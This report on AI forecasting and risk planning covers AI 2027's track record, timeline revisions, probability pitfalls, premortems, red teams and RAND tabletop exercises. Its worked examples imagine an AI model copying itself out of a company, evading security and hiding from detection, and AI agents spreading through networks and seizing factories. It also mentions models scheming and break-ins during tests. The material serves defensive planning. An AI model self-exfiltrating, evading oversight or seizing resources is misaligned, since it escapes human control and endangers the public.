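The project considers its section on coding in early 2026 very accurate. Its largest numerical error was to expect much more public attention to AI than there has been. It also wrongly expected the leading company to be secure against major criminal groups and its own staff by now. It put overall progress in August at 70% to 90% of the pace in the story, up from about 65% in February. *ai 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, which has no connection with the project, records evidence for and against each prediction.

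This is a good record for such a specific story, but the early steps were the easiest to predict because they mostly continued trends visible in 2025. As of December 2026, nobody can grade the steps the ending depends on, such as whether automated research will speed up progress many times over. The mistake about China may also matter more than a disappointing benchmark score, because fear of a unified Chinese effort helps push the committee towards the race ending.

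### How the authors have moved their dates

The authors' mode for the arrival of AGI, the single most likely year, was 2027, but their medians were later. Many readers took the title *AI 2027* to mean that they expected AGI in that year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other half thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is the end of 2029. AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median, which made the delay look larger than it was.

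The table gives the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

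Kokotajlo then moved his median for full automation of coding closer again, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Full automation here means that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. New models had done better than he expected on long coding tasks, and one impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of what full automation would require. By late November, in a discussion that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

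These changes don't discredit the authors, because forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes. But a plan that depended on their latest date would have needed rewriting several times in two years. Their forecasts since August 2026 are also narrower, because they assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. On that assumption, Brendan Halstead gives full automation of coding a 60% chance by January 2030. If a planner thinks there is a 30% chance that governments will prevent this by slowing development, her estimate should be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%.

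### Criticism of the timeline model

The original dates came partly from a model of how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The authors estimated how quickly that length was doubling and how long the tasks would have to be before AI could replace engineers. In 2025 critics objected most strongly to the assumption that the doublings might keep getting faster, because this assumption can determine the answer almost by itself. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together, however many there are, take

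4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

AI would therefore be able to complete tasks of any length within four years, even if today's systems were far weaker than they are.

Critics also found that a graph the authors had circulated did not match the typical results of their model, and the authors admitted the error. The length of coding tasks was growing at 0.66 times the predicted pace when graded against the mistaken curve, but at 1.04 times when graded against a corrected one. Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model.

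On the doublings, the authors still expect some acceleration. But the AI Futures Project now counts the disagreement over it among the "huge weaknesses" of the method, and it has added two others. One extrapolates the revenue of AI companies. The other, which it prefers, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If uplift is now *u*, the amount above 1 doubles every *d* months, and full automation corresponds to an uplift of *U*, the waiting time is

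*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates are *u* = 2, *d* = 5 and *U* = 20, which gives about 21 months, or the spring of 2028. He treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for today's uplift. Using that value and keeping his other two estimates gives about 44 months, or the spring of 2030.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as some reason for confidence. This agreement is weak evidence, because the same few people chose the inputs to each method, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

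Other critics doubt that progress will be so fast in the real world. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch adapted the scenario's models in 2025 and got later dates, because they expected research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention to slow progress. A year later, one of them wrote that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better AI could keep accelerating research with a fixed supply of computing power. He told Patel there was perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of this happening in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

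### Why detail makes a story seem likelier

A detailed scenario would be improbable as a whole even if it followed the most likely course of events at each point. Suppose it has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Once the first two have happened, it rises to 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

Some details are much less likely than 80%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that the team chose what seemed most likely for the main developments and then had to fill in details that they knew were individually unlikely. He thinks they gave the AI's particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Adding one detail with a 15% chance to the six steps would reduce the probability of the whole scenario from 26% to about 4%.

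Readers tend to find a scenario more likely when it has more detail, even though adding detail can't make it more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this mistake, the conjunction fallacy, in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983). They told students about Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about discrimination and social justice as a student. About 85% of them thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

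Experts made the same mistake about world events. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow. The second group gave a higher probability, even though its scenario required both events. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made it easier to imagine.

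Adding detail to a story about AI can make it more persuasive while making it less likely. But critics of *AI 2027* can infer too much from the low probability of one detailed story, because other routes could lead to the same outcome. Suppose there were 20 routes to a loss of control, each with a 1% chance, and no two could happen together. The total chance would be 20%, and ruling out one route would lower it only to 19%. A planner should ask for two estimates, one for the story as written and one for the same outcome by any route.

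### Probabilities that add up to more than one

Writing several stories doesn't solve this problem. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists on Canada and Japan to judge the probabilities of different futures for those countries. He then had them work through scenarios showing how each future could come about. As they imagined more ways a future could happen, they raised its probability but didn't lower the others enough to compensate, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one. The effect was strongest among the more open-minded experts, who in Tetlock's other tests usually forecast better than people committed to one big idea.

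A team working on AI could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it describes five futures, only one of which can happen, and gives them probabilities that total 120%. The simplest correction is to divide each probability by 1.2. If the team wants to leave a 10% chance for a future it hasn't thought of, it can instead multiply each original probability by 0.75.

| Future | First estimate | Rescaled to 100% | With 10% left for other futures |
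|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows or stalls | 30% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Progress continues steadily | 25% | 20.8% | 18.75% |
| Progress accelerates and people stay in control | 30% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Progress accelerates and people lose control | 20% | 16.7% | 15% |
| Governments halt development | 15% | 12.5% | 11.25% |
| Total | 120% | 100% | 90% |

The correction can change a decision. For example, if a safeguard against loss of control is worth buying only when the probability is above 18%, the first estimate justifies buying it but the rescaled one does not.

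Rescaling assumes that the team overestimated the probability of every future by the same proportion. That is probably wrong if the team spent three weeks on the loss-of-control scenario and an afternoon on each of the others. Writing down estimates before anyone starts on the stories helps the team see which probabilities rose the most and ask whether the writers learned something new or only got used to the idea.

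### No probabilities, rough ranges or a risk model

Some planners avoid these errors by giving no probabilities, as in the four sets of AI scenarios. This makes sense when the aim is to find weaknesses in a plan, since a weakness that appears in any plausible future is worth knowing about. It becomes a problem when someone has to fund a remedy, because a minister who reads four scenarios of equal length may assume each has a one-in-four chance, even though nobody has argued for that.

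A rough range, such as 1% to 10%, is often precise enough, because the planner needs a more exact figure only if a measure's break-even point lies inside the range. Governments already use rough categories. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Britain's National Risk Register, which places each danger on a grid of likelihood and impact.

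If a range doesn't settle the matter, the planner can build a risk model. Take the proposed emergency team for runaway AI, and the danger that a company's unreleased model copies itself to rented computers. An invented model of that danger for a single year could have four steps:

- a model tries to copy itself out of a company (10%);
- the copy gets past the company's security (30%);
- it runs for a week without anyone finding it (40%);
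- it does serious damage before anyone shuts it down (25%).

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.3% a year. If the damage would cost $200 billion, the average loss is $600 million a year. Suppose the emergency team costs $50 million a year and would halve the probability of the last step. The team would then save an average of $300 million a year, and it is worth having as long as the yearly probability of the damage without it is above 0.05%.

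Each step's estimate has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, which is easy to forget. A copy that has beaten a company's security is probably more capable than average, so an official who estimates a 40% chance that it could hide for a week by considering an average model has probably guessed too low. If the last two probabilities are really 60% and 50%, the yearly risk is 0.9%, three times as high.

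Small errors also build up. If the true value of every step in the original model were half the estimate, the yearly risk would be about 0.02%, and the team would not be worth its cost. If every value were twice the estimate, the risk would be 4.8%. All four estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, so analysts often run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each step from its plausible range, thousands of times, and records the spread of results. The team can also use the model to see where better evidence would help. In this case, it could test the company's security or measure how quickly the computer rental firm notices a suspicious customer.

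### What experts and regulators expect of a risk model

Touzet and colleagues find that most published work on AI risk either describes a path to harm without estimating its likelihood or only measures what an AI model can do. A test score is just one input to a risk model. A high score on a hacking test, for example, doesn't show who would use the AI model, which targets they would attack or how much damage would follow. The researchers want developers to cover the whole path from hazard to harm, allow for links between the steps, state the uncertainty and update the risk model after new tests and incidents.

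Touzet and colleagues also looked at five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. AI developers can't yet offer such guarantees, because they train their systems instead of designing each part, and nobody fully understands the result. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into provably safe AI. Until such AI exists, a risk model for AI depends more on judgement than one for a nuclear reactor.

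The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, already includes risk modelling. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to develop scenarios for each systemic risk, model how it could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. Loss of control is one of four risks they must always consider. They may give their estimates in numbers or words, so two companies could both comply and still produce results that a regulator cannot compare.

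RAND's 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls for similar scrutiny of the models that forecast AI progress. It recommends that independent teams challenge the main assumptions, test how much the results change with the inputs, and compare the predictions with events. It notes that a single team or person usually builds each influential model and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results. Models of AI risk need the same scrutiny, because a careful calculation can leave out the main danger, as the fallout forecast for Castle Bravo did.

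### What RAND's review trusts, and how it uses forecasts

Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND review, and its human authors checked and revised it. The review rates three signals about the arrival of AGI as highly robust: growth in computing power, investment, and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. It gives a medium rating to the steady improvement of models with more computing power and data, and a low rating to specific dates and predictions of economic effects. The ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, so a high rating doesn't mean that AGI is near. The rating for investment seems generous because, as the review concedes, the companies that spend the most also make many of the boldest predictions.

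They distrust specific dates for several reasons. AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a record of predicting it correctly. A study of 95 earlier predictions could not distinguish experts' predictions from other people's. The predicted date also depends heavily on the definition. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of human labour it was 2116. Experts disagree even about precise questions, such as whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. In another survey, in 2025, a quarter of them gave this at least an 81% chance and another quarter gave it 30% or less, and AI solved one of the problems in 2026.

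Forecasts can also change what happens. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. The industry adopted the trend as a target, and companies invested to keep up with it because they expected their rivals to do so. A forecast that AGI is close may likewise attract money and staff to AI companies and help bring AGI closer. It could also frighten governments into slowing development, in which case the forecast would turn out wrong because people had believed it. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, would welcome that outcome. Their next scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

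RAND's review treats forecasts mainly as a way to structure scenarios. American military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the review argues that governments should prepare for an early arrival of AGI in the same way. Forecasts help by showing which dates are plausible and what experts disagree about. The review identifies three disputes: whether current methods can produce AGI, how quickly AI would spread through the economy, and how quickly it would improve after reaching human level. Each could serve as an axis for a set of scenarios.

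The paper also points out that an official can't decide what to do from a probability alone. If there is a 20% chance of a disaster, the official needs to know whether a licensing rule would reduce that chance to 10% or leave it unchanged. The paper suggests asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how likely the disaster is with the rule and without it. This makes forecasts more useful, but the official still needs probabilities to judge how remote a catastrophe is before committing resources to preventing it.

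### Likelihood floors and short horizons

Governments often limit their lists of risks by setting a likelihood floor, a probability below which they don't consider a danger. Britain's national security risk assessment uses a floor of 1 in 100,000 a year, along with the two-year horizon for emerging risks. Such limits are sensible because the list would otherwise never end, and because nobody can reliably distinguish a chance of 1 in 200,000 from one of 1 in 2 million.

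The drawback of a floor on likelihood is that it ignores how bad an event would be. An event that would kill everyone in Britain, about 69 million people, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year would cause an average of 690 deaths a year. An accident that would kill 5,000 people and has a 1 in 100 chance each year would cause an average of 50. Yet if the first event were slightly less likely, it would fall below the floor and drop off the list, while the accident would stay.

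A probability floor can also exclude a danger because analysts have split it into detailed scenarios. Suppose the chance of losing control of an AI system is 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the floor. If analysts divide this danger into 20 equally likely scenarios, each has a chance of 1 in 200,000 a year, which is below the floor. Officials should therefore apply the floor to the danger as a whole and use the detailed scenarios only to plan for it.

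The two-year horizon is probably the more serious limit for advanced AI, since Mengesha and colleagues cite forecasts that put AI's extreme risks well above the floor. Suppose a danger will arise in 2031 and a safeguard against it takes three years to build. The danger would enter the assessment in 2029, and a safeguard started then would be ready in 2032. To finish in time, officials would have to start by 2028, when their rules would still exclude the danger.

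Officials could keep both limits for most risks and maintain a short second list of dangers that are remote or hard to estimate but would be catastrophic. The time horizon for these dangers should be at least as long as the slowest safeguard takes to build. The second list would need a maximum length, so that once it is full, anyone who wants to add a danger has to argue that it matters more than one already there.

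## Looking for the flaws in a plan: premortems and red teams

The people who wrote a plan are badly placed to find its flaws, because they have already answered every objection that occurred to them. Their colleagues may see problems but say nothing, since late criticism can look like disloyalty. Premortems and red teams are two ways to bring out the missing objections. A premortem takes an afternoon and relies mostly on people who already know the plan, while a red team may take weeks and bring in outsiders.

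### How a premortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein described the premortem method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Team members spend a few minutes independently writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially the ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded them all. Afterwards the manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

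In a premortem, people assume the plan has already failed and explain why, instead of saying what might go wrong as they would in an ordinary review. Pointing out a flaw is then no longer disloyal. Klein describes a session on software for planning air campaigns, where a man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

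In a premortem, people write alone because groups tend to follow their majority. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, says that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90% of the time.

*Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), from EFCOG, an association of contractors at American nuclear sites, describes how the contractors run a premortem. They allow up to 20 minutes of silent writing and move on when fewer than a fifth of the people are still writing. They also invite "wild card" members from outside the project. To rank the risks, they can have each person put three sticky notes on the ones that worry them most.

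### A premortem on the emergency team

Suppose, for example, that the draft plan for the minister's proposed emergency team for runaway AI includes 30 staff, a duty officer at all hours and the power to order a company to switch off a model. The leader announces that it is 2030, that a company's model has copied itself to rented computers, and that the team had everything it asked for and still failed. The table shows some reasons people might write down for the failure and a possible response to each.

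| Why the team failed | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| The company consulted its lawyers for four days before reporting the escape. | Require a first report within hours, even if the facts are incomplete. |
| The copies ran in another country, where the team's orders had no force. | Agree in advance with foreign governments and the main computer rental firms on whom to call. |
| Only the minister could sign the order, and she was on a flight. | Name two deputies. |
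| Half the technical posts were empty because AI companies paid far more. | Sign standing contracts to borrow specialists from universities. |
| Hospitals relied on the same model, so officials hesitated for a day. | List essential users and arrange substitutes for them. |
| The team's own AI tools came from the company whose model had escaped. | Keep tools from a second supplier. |

If someone writes that the model was too clever for anyone to stop, the planners have nothing to change. The leader can then ask which earlier decision would have limited the damage. The ministry could name the deputies the same afternoon, but the foreign agreements might take years, so it should start on the agreements first.

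It is worth doing a second round in which the team imagines that following its plan perfectly made things worse. For example, the team might have switched off a widely used model because of a false alarm, or a later government might have used the team's powers against a company that the government's opponents relied on.

### An essay that looks back from a failed 2030

In July 2026 the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, published an essay called *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen*. He supposes that within about a decade the arrival of AGI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and he sorts the possible causes into five overlapping families:

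- catastrophic misuse, in which people use AI for cyberattacks or for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- concentration of power in a few people, through extreme inequality or because someone uses AI to turn a democracy into an authoritarian state;
- a geopolitical shift that gives authoritarian countries power over democracies;
- a "hot mess", in which many lesser troubles combine and no single cause explains the outcome.

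If the transition does go badly, Barak guesses that it will be chaotic. In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their most lucrative customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and bars all new models from general release, so that only AI companies and the security services have the best ones. China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

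Like any long story, this one is unlikely to happen exactly as told. But it includes a kind of failure missing from the table, in which the government's reaction to an attack does more harm than the attack itself. An emergency team that has planned only how to impose restrictions should therefore also plan how to lift them.

Barak also warns that a measure against one family of risks can make another worse. For example, limiting access to powerful models can prevent misuse but concentrate power. The planners could check each change in the table for such side effects.

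The essay differs from Klein's exercise in two ways. Barak had no particular plan to test, so he lists causes of disaster rather than flaws in a plan. He also wrote the list alone, and he works for a company that sells access to AI. He favours continuing to release advanced models widely, with safeguards, which is also in his employer's interest, though he writes that the opinions are his own. He thinks loss of control is less likely than some fear, because today's models usually fail in ways related to the task they were given and don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests fit that description. He accepts that more capable models might start to scheme. A ministry that uses his five families should also ask for a list from someone who thinks loss of control is the most likely of them.

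### What the experiments on premortems measured

Klein writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". He cites experiments from 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. But according to Collins, in *The premortem*, the researchers found only that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. They did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so the word "correctly" has no basis in their results. STVP, a Stanford entrepreneurship programme, nevertheless repeats Klein's claim word for word, and the nuclear contractors cite the figure as a gain in the ability to identify risks. A team that lists 13 reasons instead of ten benefits only if at least one of the extra three is both true and new.

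Collins also describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced students' confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. The students who imagined failure also regained the most confidence after thinking of solutions. Since people are often too optimistic about their own plans, lower confidence is probably an improvement. But nobody carried out this plan, so the experiment can't show whether the students' confidence became more accurate, and a premortem might lower confidence in a good plan just as much.

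The most useful evidence comes from a 2016 study by Gallop and colleagues, again as reported by Collins. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which risks had surprised its managers. Teams that held a premortem identified more of those risks than teams that brainstormed in the usual way. A panel of senior academics also judged more of the premortem teams' risks to be both creative and plausible. However, the study tested only one plan, which was technical.

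Finding a flaw doesn't mean that anyone will fix it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports experiments, run with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, in which 2,345 people predicted sports results or set themselves goals. Holding a premortem made people less confident, but also more likely to blame failure on bad luck and other things outside their control. Those who held one did no more than the other groups to improve their results. These people were working alone on personal goals, whereas a ministry can at least make a named official responsible for each change. Teams of Army cadets, by contrast, committed fewer fouls in timed field exercises after a premortem than after checking their plans with a standard military method.

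A department that can't gather everyone in one room could still collect the lists by email. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found no significant difference in how far confidence fell between students working alone and those working in groups, although with only 43 students the study could easily have missed one.

Nuclear contractors have the longest practical record of using premortems. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, they identified 1,232 risks in 39 premortems, which took about three hours each on average. Of the 425 risks that ended up on the official registers of projects there, 313, or 74%, came from premortems. That figure overstates how much the premortems added, because they came first and were credited with obvious risks that any method would have found.

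The other 26% are a reminder that one session misses things. Two groups working separately can estimate how much they have both missed with a method that biologists use to count fish. If one group finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the total number is roughly

*a* × *b* / *m*.

If one group lists 20 flaws, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimate is 30 flaws in total. The groups have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the groups work independently, and neither assumption is quite true. The estimate also leaves out flaws that nobody knows enough to see. For example, two groups of fallout forecasters at Bikini could have agreed perfectly and both ignored the top of the cloud. The planners should therefore treat the result as a minimum.

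### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A simpler way to get criticism is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the plan. The Catholic Church created the first such post in 1587 to oppose candidates for sainthood. Nemeth has long doubted that a devil's advocate works as well as real disagreement, and she describes two experiments comparing them in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

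In the first, groups of four considered how much money an injured person should receive. They sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, which let the experimenters control every message. All the participants favoured a low payment. In some groups, one member appeared to believe in a high payment. In others, that member made the same arguments but had been asked by the experimenter to act as a devil's advocate. Afterwards, people who had faced the apparently sincere dissenter had considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate had thought of more reasons for their original view.

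The second experiment, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), measured the number and quality of the solutions people found to a management problem. It included a devil's advocate who really held the view she was assigned to argue, and the others knew this. She still did not produce the benefits of a dissenter who appeared to be arguing unprompted. That dissenter was in fact an accomplice typing from the same script as the devil's advocate, so the difference depended on whether the group thought someone had told her to argue.

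Other research is more favourable to the technique. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise more than 20 years of studies in which groups performed better with a devil's advocate than with expert advice that nobody challenged. The same was true of dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes an alternative plan. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, calls the evidence mixed. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what was compared, since a devil's advocate can be better than no critic and worse than a sincere one. Nemeth's groups also held short, scripted discussions of problems in which they had no stake, so the gap between a devil's advocate and a sincere critic may be smaller when a ministry argues about its own plan.

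A planner should therefore look for someone who really disagrees with the plan before appointing someone to pretend to. When the Church was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church decided his argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects it examined the evidence more carefully because of him. The emergency team's planners could invite a civil liberties lawyer who thinks the team would have too much power and an AI researcher who thinks it would have far too little.

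If everyone available agrees with the plan, a written case against it may be the best substitute for a real dissenter. Nemeth told Schlitz that staff at Finchwood Capital, an investment firm, choose a stock, spend several days writing about why the choice is wrong, and then answer questions about what they wrote. She thinks this is about as close to real dissent as a firm can get without a dissenter, though she gives no figures for its effect on the firm's returns.

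### Setting up a red team

Nemeth also doubts red teams, because their members are playing a role too. But a red team can find facts as well as make arguments. If it calls the emergency team's duty officer at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and nobody answers, it has found a real flaw, whatever the caller believes about the plan.

The red team should be independent of the plan's author, who should not choose its members or control their pay or promotion. Complete outsiders may not know how the ministry works, so a mixture is usually best, perhaps a former official, a security specialist from an AI company and someone who has managed emergencies in another field. The team needs access to the full draft, the legal advice and the people who would carry out the plan. If it sees only a summary, it will spend its time on objections that are already dealt with in the full draft.

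The minister should give the red team a written mandate that states how long the work will last, which assumptions the team may attack, and whether it may recommend that the ministry abandon the plan. Without that last permission, the team can only suggest improvements, even if it thinks the plan should be dropped.

The plan's owner then has to answer every serious finding in writing by a fixed date. She can change the plan, explain why the finding is wrong, or accept the risk under her own name. Someone senior to her should read the answers, since otherwise she is the only judge of objections to her own work.

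Red teams also have drawbacks. Five people working for six weeks use 30 person-weeks of skilled labour, and a detailed account of how to defeat an emergency team would help an attacker if it leaked. People who get credit only for finding flaws will also report trivial ones. The minister can limit this by asking the red team to rank the five most serious flaws and say what evidence would persuade it that each had been fixed.

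### How the Pentagon set aside a defeat in 2002

Even a strong red team achieves little if the people in charge can discard its results. In July and August 2002, the American military held Millennium Challenge, a war game involving more than 13,500 service members as well as simulated forces, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. The command wanted to assess a new way of fighting called Rapid Decisive Operations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded the enemy. Early in the game, OODA Loop recounts, he struck first and sank a fleet of 16 American ships in a simulated attack.

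The organisers suspended the game, restored the fleet and started again with tighter limits on the enemy. Van Riper said they barred his side from using certain weapons and made it reveal where some of its units were. The American side won. The command admitted in its own report that the organisers constrained the enemy "to the point where the end state was scripted".

They had a reasonable case for continuing. The exercise had to test 51 military initiatives, and they could not send thousands of troops home just because the simulated ships had sunk. "You can't stop the entire game when one side gets too clever," one officer said in a press report carried by Dawn.

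Their conclusions are harder to defend. The Spokesman-Review reports that the 752-page official account called the game a "major milestone" and the loss of an entire carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful". Van Riper's report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), points to a flaw in the original design. The analysis plan defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept. This definition did not include rejecting the concept, so even a crushing defeat could count as a successful experiment.

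Van Riper's report stayed secret for 22 years. The Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher asked for it (National Security Archive, 2024). Anderson and Dilegge (2015) say in *Six Rules for Wargaming* that the command's credibility never recovered. Neither Anderson, who served on the red team, nor Van Riper is neutral, but the official admission about scripting supports their main complaint.

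The minister can avoid the same trap by writing down, before the red team starts, a result that would make her drop the plan. For instance, she might give up the power to switch off models if the red team shows that copies would usually spread out of reach before anyone could use the power. If she continues anyway, others can see that she has changed her standard.

### Signs that nobody has really attacked the plan

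A ministry can go through all these steps and learn nothing. To check whether a premortem raises anything new, the plan's owner can write down the objections she expects and seal the list beforehand. If people raise only objections that are already on the list, they either had nothing to add or did not dare to say it. She may be able to find out which by asking them to write their objections on anonymous slips of paper.

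Another check is to compare the drafts from before and after the exercise. A good plan can remain unchanged, but then the written answers should show why each objection was wrong. A real change usually alters a budget, a deadline, a legal power or who is responsible. A new promise to "coordinate with international partners" barely counts, because nobody has to do anything differently.

It is also a bad sign if the plan's author chose the red team, because people tend to pick critics whose judgement they respect, and these are often people who agree with them. Mixing sexes and races doesn't guarantee a range of opinions either. Nemeth points out that American presidents appoint mixed cabinets but choose the members for loyalty and similar views. Before appointing anyone, the minister could ask each candidate whether they would approve the plan as drafted. If all five would, she should replace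 some of them with people who wouldn't.

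## Rehearsing an AI crisis in a tabletop exercise

A tabletop exercise lets the officials who would carry out a plan practise making urgent decisions together in a simulated crisis. They may never have done this before, even if a red team has already checked the written plan for gaps. An afternoon's exercise might reveal that the emergency team's duty officer and the minister's deputy each expected the other to phone the AI company.

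### RAND's "Day After" format

RAND runs its AI exercises in a format called "The Day After". It first used the format to study nuclear proliferation and later applied it to attacks on computer networks, with senior security officials and people from the telecommunications industry as players, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. The AI version takes two hours and requires no preparation, so busy people can attend and RAND can repeat it with many groups. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, which took more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per run. The number of runs has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

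*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which 10 to 16 people play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Players represent the interests of their assigned post but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

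In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players ask questions, discuss their options and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they repeat these steps. The facilitator then asks what they now think of their first response. Some groups also "backcast", which means working out what someone could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

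Note-takers record the discussion. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from all the runs of a scenario to answer three questions:

- Which issues were the players trying to make sense of, and what information did they want?
- Which response capabilities did they wish they had?
- Which playbooks, or written plans, should someone have prepared?

The answers go into an after-action report, the written record of what an exercise showed and what should change. The questions are useful because each answer identifies work that could start before a crisis. But they also influence the result, because people looking for missing capabilities will find some. A long list of gaps therefore doesn't prove that a government is badly prepared overall.

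### The Robot Insurgency, turn by turn

At the start of the Robot Insurgency scenario, a huge cyberattack has hit the United States. It has taken over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power supplies, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the players have to advise the president.

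The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are seizing factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

RAND ran the scenario four times over two months in 2025, with 50 players in all.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
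| Current or former senior decision-makers | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Every group spent much of the first turn considering who had launched the attack, because the best response depended on it. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a runaway AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks, which would be hard to do if the United States was also mobilising against it.

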